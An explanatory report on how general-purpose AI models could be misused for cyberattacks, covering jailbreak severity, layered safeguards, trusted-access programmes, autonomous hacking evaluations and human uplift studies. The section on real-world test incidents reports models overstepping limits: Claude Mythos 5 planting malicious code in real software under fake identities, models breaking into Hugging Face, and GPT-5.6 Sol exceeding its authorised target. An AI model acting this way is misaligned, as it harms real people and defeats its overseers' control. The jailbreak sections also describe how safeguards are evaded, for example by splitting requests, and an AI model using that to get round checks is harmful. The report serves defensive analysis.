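# Cyber misuse of general-purpose AI models: jailbreaks, critical infrastructure and how severity is judged

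## What is a jailbreak, and what stands between an AI model and a cyberattack?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that it answers a request it would normally refuse. A person can type the prompts or have a program send them, without breaking into the AI company's computers. This report focuses on requests that concern cyberattacks, made to general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which people use for writing, research and a great deal of programming.

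A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to do something, such as let a stranger run commands on the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the software's maker nor the public knows about, so nobody has written a fix for it.

Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes much more work than finding it, and one exploit is rarely a complete attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this distinction was behind Anthropic's caution over Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. The model could find complex vulnerabilities, but Anthropic was more worried that it could also turn them into the building blocks of exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

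### Why a coding model learns to find flaws

Looking for a vulnerability mostly means reading code and asking what happens when the input is unexpected, much like looking for an ordinary bug. Writing an exploit is also programming, but for a hostile purpose. Training that improves a model's coding therefore tends to improve its hacking, even if no one intends it to.

That seems to be what happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Rathod (2026) quotes Anthropic's security researchers calling the model's skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." Both accounts rely on Anthropic's own description of its training, but the mechanism is plausible.

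If it is right, a developer cannot easily build an excellent coding model that lacks hacking skills. Anthropic's current products reflect this. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. The public model has the same hacking skills, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them.

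Nearly every cybersecurity skill is dual use, meaning that defenders and attackers both want it, so the simple approach of blocking all security requests would also block defenders. A bank scanning its own code for vulnerabilities needs the same work from the model as a gang scanning that code. After restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers, the automated filters around the model, are meant to sort requests into.

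| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; authorised mock attacks; security assessments of industrial controls or payment networks | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Surveying publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
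| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

Even the prohibited category contains work that defenders do regularly. Anthropic puts an activity there when it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders, or when the possible harm is very high.

Vulnerability finding falls under two rows of the table. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to let it find the rest. That makes sense as a way to limit harm, but it looks awkward to enforce. A request to check some code looks much the same whether the flaw is easy or hard to find, and which flaws should be blocked changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

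### The stages of an intrusion

An attack on an organisation usually has several stages. The attacker finds a way into the network, then gains further rights, because an ordinary employee's account allows far less than an administrator's. They move from the first machine they reached to the ones they need for their goal. Finally, they carry out that goal, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom or stopping a service.

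A model might help with one of these stages, or it might work through several by itself, acting, reading the result and choosing the next step. Anthropic calls this second kind of use agentic hacking, and designed Fable 5's classifiers to cover both it and the writing of exploits. An attacker who gets stuck at any stage doesn't achieve the final effect, so defenders have several chances to interfere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models it released in July, describes safeguards based on the same reasoning, with barriers at many points along the chain.

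### The layers of safeguards

Developers call this approach defence in depth. Each layer leaks, and they hope that few attacks will find a hole in all of them.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The next layer consists of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model produces. When a classifier stopped a request to Fable 5 at launch, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice saying so.

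OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with OpenAI's written policy and blocks it if the risk is too high. In the two larger models of the family, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, and can pause the text for a second check. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples, compared with 94.8% in biology. OpenAI does not explain the gap, but harmful work may be harder to distinguish from ordinary work in security than in biology.

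An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless. Developers counter this by monitoring across conversations. OpenAI runs automated systems that search for patterns no single exchange would reveal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring that all traffic on models of this class be retained for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Business customers lose some privacy as a result, although Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data and to log all human access to it.

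Another safeguard is to act against the user's account. Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit or end their access, though under its policy a block is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. OpenAI can also move an account to stricter blocking, but it acknowledges that acting on whole accounts is imprecise because so much cybersecurity work is dual use.

All of these layers except refusal training work only if the company runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it themselves, so its maker can train it to refuse but cannot watch, block or ban the people who use it.

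### Trusted access for defenders

The difference between a legitimate test and a crime is often who is doing it and whether the system's owner agreed. A classifier can't determine either from a prompt. Trusted access programmes try to supply this information by checking people before relaxing the safeguards for them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as a shift in focus from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

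Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start, working first with the makers and operators of software that much of the world relies on. Named launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 initial partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare better represented. By that point, verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws took longer than finding them.

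OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is open to more people. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or check that a fix works, but credential theft and attacks on other people's systems stay blocked. A smaller group, with stronger verification, gets a more permissive model for authorised mock attacks.

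Anthropic now has something similar for defenders outside Glasswing. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers:

- **Defense Access** is open to individuals as well as organisations. Individuals show government identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations with teams that test defences by attacking them, with up to 75 approved users each.
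- **Specialized Access** covers authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier. The checks for the lower tiers can be quick. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after registering.

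Vetting makes approved accounts a target, since anyone who steals one gains its privileges. Both companies therefore require stronger login security from approved users. Companies can also limit the danger by giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return results such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit.

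Selective access also raises a political objection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that it lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small water utility that never applies, or fails the checks, gets only the public model.

### The safety margin and its price

The safety margin also affects users of the public model. A classifier makes mistakes in both directions near the line between what it blocks and what it allows. Anthropic deliberately sets that line so that the classifier also blocks a margin of requests that are probably harmless. A request then has to look very clearly safe to be allowed, and fewer dangerous requests get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

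It is hard to say how much this disrupts users' work. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure counts every block, including correct ones, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and does not measure how many blocks were mistakes. It is also an average over all users, including those who never ask about security, so the share could be far higher for someone who reviews code for vulnerabilities all day.

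The margin can also grow, as it did when Anthropic trained a new classifier in June to stop one reported jailbreak. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The trade-off can improve as classifiers get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before.

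### Three kinds of jailbreak

The margin matters for judging jailbreaks because a jailbreak can get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic made this distinction on June 30, 2026, during a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5.

A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request falls within the safety margin or, at worst, in the ambiguous area just beyond it, so the help the user gets is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that the safeguards exist to stop. Anthropic usually rates these jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because other harmful behaviours remain blocked. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with a single technique.

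Anthropic had an interest in this scheme, since it placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then in the minor category. The scheme also combines how dangerous the released behaviour is with how many behaviours are released. A jailbreak that releases only one thing could still be grave if that thing is an unknown flaw in very widely used software, and Anthropic's later draft of a severity scale allows for this.

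OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns between user and model. It argues that if every turn needs a fresh jailbreak, the model's performance degrades and the attacker's costs rise exponentially.

A hypothetical example shows when that holds. Suppose a jailbreak works on 95% of turns and the job takes 100 turns. The attacker has about a 0.6% chance of finishing without being blocked. If each block forces a restart, the job would take roughly 3,400 turns on average, but only about 105 if the attacker can retry the blocked turn and carry on. Blocks therefore add much work only if they set the attacker back, which is a reason to combine classifiers with monitoring and account bans.

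### The capability behind the jailbreak

A jailbreak adds no skill to a model. OpenAI tested this on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, using the best universal jailbreak its automated testing had found. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Even a perfect jailbreak can only give an attacker the help the model could provide without restrictions, which is little if the model is weak.

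A jailbreak's severity also depends on what attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, assuming no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same discovery today would give an attacker nothing new, because scanners already detect Log4Shell.

This baseline is likely to keep rising. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If they did, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would matter less, because attackers could get the same help from another model without a jailbreak.

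## What can today's models do in a cyberattack when their safeguards are off?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 attempts, with no human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release, ran the attempts with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Tests like this are the best public guide to what a model could do after a complete jailbreak.

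### A network with no planted way in

AISI runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can try an attack from start to finish. In its earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to find a way in that nobody intended.

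Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of computers, for corporate, management and research work. Administrators make sensitive changes from a dedicated machine, and software on the computers automatically looks for malicious activity. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

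The model starts on a computer that can reach this network, but it has no login for the network. Its goal is to gain administrator control of the research group's Windows computers. AISI gives it only that goal, so the model has to plan the attack, link the steps together and recover when something fails.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, also succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's top model in July, failed every time, though AISI noted that more time or different prompting might have helped it. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

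Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. More importantly, all 12 runs were against the same network, so they can't show how often the model would get into a different one.

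How the models got in may matter more than the score. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI described this as "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. A model that only applies known techniques mostly saves attackers time, but this kind of research could give them expertise they lack.

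AISI also misconfigured a router, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

### How quickly the scores have risen

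AISI's best-known earlier range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small corporate network that ends in a complete takeover. The attacker already has initial access, and nobody defends the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of the range. The Decoder reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, and performance kept improving up to that limit. A score on this range therefore partly reflects how many tokens the tester allows.

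AISI has since tested a second version of Mythos Preview, so there are now two different scores for that model. The table shows how many complete takeovers AISI reported on each range.

| Published | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
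| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 out of 10 would not be convincing by itself, because a gap at least that large would turn up more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. But AISI reported in May that the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The change from the spring to the autumn is much harder to attribute to chance.

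AISI also sets shorter tasks called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to defeat a system's security and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview. When AISI compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, they scored 68.6% and 71.4% respectively, which is too close to rank them. These tasks test one skill at a time, so a high score doesn't mean a model can carry out a whole attack.

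AISI estimates how long a cyber task models can complete, measured by the time a human would need for it. In February 2026, it shortened its estimate of how quickly that length doubles from eight months to 4.7 months, according to the news site tokenfeed. At the new rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with slightly less than threefold at the old rate.

Even the faster estimate of 4.7 months soon looked too slow. The Decoder reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had risen sharply above the earlier trend and nearly exhausted AISI's tests, which made forecasting unreliable. The 4.7-month figure is best treated as a description of the pace up to early 2026. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown.

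Open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with better defences than the old ones, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, and the new result suggests that it has stayed about the same.

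### From a known flaw to a working exploit

A cyber range measures whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. Tests of exploit writing separate strong models better than many older benchmarks do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that models scored so close to the maximum on the older benchmarks that the results didn't show Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in writing exploits.

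*ExploitGym* (2026) shows that lead more clearly. Its 898 tasks are built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In each task, the model is given the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code on the target. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 tasks (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (about 13%).

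By September the best score was considerably higher. OpenAI ran an updated version of the test with 869 tasks, which gave no credit for partial progress or for exploiting a different flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The task sets differ, so these figures don't give an exact improvement, but the new test alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

Tests that use known vulnerabilities can overstate a model's ability. *ExploitBench* (2026) covers 41 known flaws in V8 and gives credit for each stage between triggering a flaw and taking control of the program. GPT-6 Astra got the maximum score, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

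OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks using only vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39.0%, according to noze. This score is probably a better guide to how the model would handle new flaws. The model also found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about when it set the tasks.

GPT-6 Astra also did well on private software that it could not have seen in training. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how programs behave without their source code, using 262 programs from 19 pieces of privately developed software. With four attempts at each, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another OpenAI test, which used software similar to the company's internal systems, GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws there were zero-days.

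### Attacks on real, hardened software

Finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software and then exploiting it is harder still. In a laboratory, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could do this to a widely deployed browser and an operating-system kernel. The model got the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

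After 29 hours, GPT-6 Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protective isolation. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the public release. That took another 12 hours. The model also found an unknown flaw in the operating system and used it to gain greater privileges, all within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names.

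This was a clear change from July, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could find flaws and develop parts of exploits but had completed no autonomous end-to-end attack on hardened targets (systems with extra protections). OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, the level below "Critical". GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, and the company gave the two GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November.

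A model can meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways, which OpenAI set out before the September release:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when it gets only a high-level goal.

The public evidence for the first condition is mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved, according to Irregular's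 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

It isn't clear how this fits with OpenAI's browser result. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened", or the 64 helper agents may explain the difference. Either way, success against a browser and a kernel doesn't establish success against "many" critical systems. AISI's Zero Energy result supports the rating better because it closely fits the second condition, although it comes from a single simulated network.

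Anthropic's models have improved too, although AISI published no Zero Energy results for them alongside OpenAI's. Anthropic described the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in their system card as the strongest overall of any model it had released. The models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was even better at finding bugs.

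### What the tests leave out

Most importantly, these ranges lack active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. In a real company, defenders who notice an intruder can disconnect computers, change passwords and remove the attacker's access. They would have had more than 15 hours to do so during the median GPT-6.2 Astra run. Many organisations would still miss the warning signs, but the test can't measure how often the attack would go unnoticed.

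In Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% in exploiting vulnerabilities and in simulated network attacks, but 52% in evading detection. This suggests that stealth is a relative weakness, though short challenges are a poor test of whether a model could hide from an alert security team for days.

AISI also left out some technical defences. It switched off a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets because the feature worked badly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards. A well-run company would be better protected, although many real organisations install updates late.

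Zero Energy is also much smaller than most corporate networks. It has no cloud services, no real employees and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. Thesis9 notes that this gave the model less to search through but also fewer ways in. The model's goal was narrow too. It had to gain an administrator's control, which is a major step, but it did not have to steal data unnoticed, keep its access for weeks or stop a service from working.

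Other limits mean the tests could understate the danger. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or better supporting software might improve them. A skilled person could help even more by steering the model away from dead ends. OpenAI's browser test deliberately excluded such guidance, though OpenAI acknowledges that people normally guide this kind of research.

Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. This is a serious gap for judging jailbreaks, because someone who jailbreaks a model will often work alongside it, and we can't infer how much a beginner or an expert would gain from a score for what the model does alone.

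### When tests reached real systems

Some 2026 tests affected systems and people outside the laboratory. In July, during an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by planting malicious code in software they might use. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the model created fake identities to submit the code and that Anthropic judged its behaviour severe. OpenAI models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that, without its product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

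These incidents show that models can act against real systems as well as simulated ones. No attacker had jailbroken the models or asked them to harm those targets, so the incidents are not evidence of misuse. They also don't show how easily a member of the public could get the same behaviour from a model with its safeguards on.

A model's own judgement about whether its actions are harmful may not be a reliable barrier to misuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

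## What kinds of help could a jailbreak give, and how much of it would be new?

Scores on cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone. A jailbreak gives some of that ability to a person who already has skills, tools and access to other AI models. Uplift is what the jailbroken model adds to these, so an answer that greatly helps one attacker can be useless to another.

### Five kinds of help

The simplest kind of help is knowledge. A model can explain how a system works, what an error message means or what attackers usually try next. Novices gain most from this because experts know most of it already, although an expert in web servers may be close to a novice with a power station's controls. A jailbreak probably adds least here, because textbooks cover much of the material and Anthropic doesn't intend Fable 5's classifiers to block widely known security practices.

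Speed usually helps experts more than novices, because a novice who can't complete an attack gains little from reaching the same obstacle sooner. When a skilled intruder works faster, defenders have less time to respond, and they had little time even before the strongest models arrived. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network. That figure covers criminal intrusions in general, including those without AI.

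Scale means attacking more targets, or handling more stolen data, with the same number of people. Organised groups gain most because they already know how to turn many break-ins into money. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research released around August's Black Hat security conference, which found that AI was adding speed and scale without replacing the methods defenders already face. The added speed and scale could still be a serious change. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, that cheaper attacks can favour attackers even if both sides adopt the same models equally fast, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in.

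A model can also replace scarce expertise, such as the ability to write an exploit. Less skilled attackers have the most to gain, because experts can do the work themselves or know someone who can. But if only some of a model's exploits work, and it takes an expert to tell which, the attacker still needs the expert. This may be one reason why such gains have been hard to see in practice. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported the view of Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, that reliance on AI has led attackers to make many mistakes, with little evidence of greater sophistication.

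Finally, a model can carry out an attack autonomously. Hacking suits autonomous models because, as Aldasoro and colleagues explain, an attack is a sequence of steps, and each step produces logs, error messages or code that the model can use to check whether it worked. Novices can use such a model to attempt attacks they don't understand, and experts can delegate work to it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects attackers to manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of an intrusion. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so agents that help with many tasks could transform it.

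### Studies of people working with AI

The best controlled evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report giving 157 people three simulated attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

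Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of the completion estimates were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Splitting the 157 participants by skill and access to AI left small groups, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

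AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that participants gained enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. This suggests that the models of 2025 helped more people start an attack but helped few of them complete it.

The trial measured the uplift from models with safeguards, so a jailbreak might have increased it. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. But the participants struggled so much with the harder chains that refusals were probably not the main obstacle.

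The models in RAND's trial were out of date by the time RAND published it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available to the public in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened minimally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

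Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but they ran the agent themselves and did not test novices. In one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. Even so, the increase from almost no completions to all of them is large. It also required no special access or elaborate prompting, so a jailbreak would add little on tasks like these.

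Better models explain part of this change, and the switch from a chatbot to an agent may explain part of it too. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the switch matters. It studied 41 contestants who could use a chat assistant during a live 24-hour hacking contest at a US university, and it also tested autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, and cost about $96 to run.

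The people using the assistant often limited what it could achieve. Those with more expertise gave it detailed technical context, while many novices repeated their requests in the hope of a better answer. An agent avoids this problem because it writes its own instructions and chooses its own tools. Skill with AI could partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Some beginners used the assistant to learn what they needed, and solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and only three of the 41 contestants counted as security experts, so it provides little evidence about what experts gain.

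AI seems to help strong teams mainly by making them faster. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI solved challenges faster in benchmarks run by the training company Hack The Box, but the top human team solved more of them.

None of these studies compared the same people using a model with and without a jailbreak. They measured how much AI helps a person. If the model was unrestricted, that is an upper limit on how much a jailbreak helps, but RAND's trial used a restricted model, so its result is not such a limit.

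### Where Anthropic draws its lines

Anthropic's four categories sort requests by activity, regardless of the kind of help the model would give. The categories differ mostly in who benefits. Prohibited use favours attackers, low-risk dual use tends to favour defenders, and benign use offers little or no opportunity for abuse. High-risk dual use is everyday work for security professionals that deliberately imitates an attack, so its legitimacy depends only on who is doing it and whether they have permission.

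The high-risk category matters most for banks. It includes security assessments of payment systems, messaging between banks, clearing and settlement, and the systems that match trades on exchanges. The public model should therefore refuse these assessments even when a bank is testing its own systems.

These classifiers do not cover fraud, scams or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic blocks some out-of-scope activities with separate classifiers. A phishing message that delivers malware is prohibited use. A scam that only persuades someone to send money is out of scope if it involves no malware or other cyber element, so getting past the cyber classifiers would give the scammer no additional help.

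### Why finding vulnerabilities is the hardest case

Finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it, and the person asking may not yet know which they will do. The security community has long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The US government has taken the same position in the vast majority of cases.

Anthropic therefore tries to block the automatic generation of exploits, but it tries to block vulnerability finding only when it is "high-uplift", its term for finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It also describes these flaws as very complex ones that usually only top security experts can identify. A flaw can fit the second description without fitting the first. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese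 company Z.ai, had beaten Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Once GLM-5.3 became freely available, anyone with the model could presumably find some flaws that only an expert could find before. Finding those flaws would then no longer be high-uplift by Anthropic's definition, even if it remained difficult for people.

A definition based only on widely available models leaves out researchers and specialised tools. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests.

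Attackers can sometimes learn about a flaw from its fix instead of finding it themselves. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive them in an update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Restrictions on finding vulnerabilities can't prevent this, which supports Anthropic's decision to put its firmer limit on writing exploits. However, that limit doesn't apply to GLM-5.3.

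### Uplift compared with what?

Almost any capable model gives uplift to someone who has only a search engine, but much less to someone who already runs the best open-weight model. RAND's trial compared people with AI to people without it, which is the right way to test whether AI matters. For judging a jailbreak, the better comparison is with the tools an attacker could use without it. Anthropic includes vulnerability scanners, public exploit tools and comparable publicly deployed resources in that baseline.

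Open-weight models matter most here because their makers can't monitor or ban the people who run them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

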